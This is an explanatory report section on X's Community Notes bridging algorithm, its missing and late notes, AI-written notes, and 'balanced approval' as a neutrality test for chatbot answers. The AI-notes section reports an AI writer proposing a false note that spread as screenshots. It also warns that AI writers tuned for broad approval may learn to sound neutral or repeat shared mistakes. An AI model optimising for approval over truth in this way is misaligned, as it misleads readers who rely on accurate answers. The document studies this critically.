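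Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested whether notes change what readers believe by showing Twitter users potentially misleading posts with or without a note. In the survey they used to choose a formula, notes selected by the bridging method made people 41 percent less likely to agree with a post's main claim, compared with 22 percent for notes selected by the 84 percent rule. In a second survey, the figure for bridging was 26 percent. The first figure may have been partly luck, since picking the best of several methods tends to favor one that did unusually well. The second survey also included notes that scored slightly too low for display.

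In the surveys, readers who saw a note agreed less with the post's claim, but their ratings of the post's accuracy barely changed. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that people may accept that a specific claim is wrong and still call the post accurate because they feel it expresses a larger truth. A rating form for chat answers should therefore ask about a specific claim, such as how likely it is that antibiotics clear up a cold faster, rather than whether the answer is "accurate".

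### Missing notes, late notes and shared mistakes

The most common failure of Community Notes is that no note appears. Fortune (2024) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, examined 283 misleading posts about US elections and found that volunteers had written accurate notes for 209 of them (74 percent), but the notes weren't displayed. These 209 included posts claiming that the 2020 election was stolen. The failure therefore came at the rating stage.

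The problem was still severe two years later. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reported that NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sources, found no note on 93.1 percent of the false claims it had collected about the midterm elections.

This follows fairly directly from the formula, which treats an accurate note that only one side accepts the same as the partisan note in the table. Wojcik and colleagues chose strict settings because they thought displaying a bad note was worse than missing a good one. That is reasonable for a platform, but the absence of a note is very weak evidence of whether a post is true. A company that trained an assistant only on notes with broad approval would have few examples from the most bitterly disputed subjects.

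Notes also arrive late, because raters on both sides have to see them first. ISD, a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation, found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. Most people who see a post do so in the first few hours. An assistant's developers could wait much longer for labels, so the delay matters less for training.

The system also has weaknesses in how it treats raters. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that it gives everyone equal influence after adjusting for viewpoint. A virologist's rating of a vaccine note therefore counts no more than anyone else's. The 2022 version also excluded raters whose early ratings matched the system's provisional verdicts less than 66 percent of the time. This filters out careless people, but it could also remove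 an informed minority on questions that most people get wrong.

A single left–right scale may be too simple as well. Wojcik and colleagues used one because a second dimension barely improved their predictions on the early data. Using far more ratings, *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found a second dimension of disagreement that also predicted ratings on topics the researchers had not used to estimate it. A note can therefore get good ratings from both left and right while dividing people in some other way that the formula doesn't measure.

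### When AI models write the notes

Notes written by AI models now compete for this kind of approval. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes, according to the news site Indicator. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X itself runs the six that dominate the system.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer that posted 1,614 notes on X over three months. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the center and on the right all rated the AI notes higher on average, and among centrists the advantage was about 10 percentage points. But X displayed only 13 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18 percent of the human ones. The AI writer could start only after users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and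 collected fewer ratings. X's scoring formula pulls the scores of notes with fewer ratings toward zero. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18).

Raters tended to describe the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced. Good sources make a note more likely to be true, but a neutral tone doesn't. If developers tune their AI writers to win broad approval, the writers could learn to sound balanced or to repeat mistakes that both sides share.

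So far, raters have caught at least some bad notes. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note wrongly claiming that a video of a Boston protest was from 2017. Raters never approved it, but CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that screenshots of the draft spread anyway and became the basis for a since-deleted post by Senator Ted Cruz.

### Balanced approval of AI answers

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to chatbots. It defines an answer as politically neutral if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, and if it has the smallest gap in approval between the sides among all answers that meet this condition. Unlike Community Notes, the method relies on people's own statements of where they stand on each issue.

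The researchers chose 20 disputed US policy questions, such as whether abortion should be legal, and collected 1,600 AI answers to prompts based mostly on Reddit posts. Each of 7,434 participants rated four answers. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
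| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Both sides liked Grok's ordinary answers almost equally, but both liked the two-paragraph answers more, which shows why the first condition matters. The two-paragraph answers came closest to the definition on 60 percent of the issues. Each side's approval of them was only 0.06 lower than its approval of an answer that took its own side, though the gap was much larger on some issues, including abortion for conservatives.

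The results are less encouraging for separating truth from approval. Participants also rated whether each answer was fair, whether it was biased and whether it included their view, and all these ratings correlated strongly with approval. On average, people rated an answer that argued only their own side about as fair as one that presented both. Perceived fairness therefore can't replace a question about truth, which was also true in the experiments where people saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased.

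Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values, and they acknowledge that approval isn't the same as truth. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers, saying there weren't two sides to consider. That is an opinion about vouchers, but the same objection would be fair if an answer gave a paragraph to the case for treating colds with antibiotics.

Proponents of balanced approval expect that it would still push AI models toward accuracy, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. This is plausible when the other side can spot the error, but people also object to accurate statements they dislike. If an answer that states an unwelcome fact gets approval of 0.85 from one side and 0.45 from the other, while a vaguer answer gets 0.65 from both, a rule that favors balanced approval selects the vaguer answer.

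Stray and colleagues leave to future research whether the answer with the most balanced approval is also the most accurate. This would be fairly easy to test with politically charged questions that have known answers, such as whether crime rose in a particular year. People on both sides would rate several answers of varying accuracy, and researchers would check how often the answer with the most balanced approval was the most accurate one.
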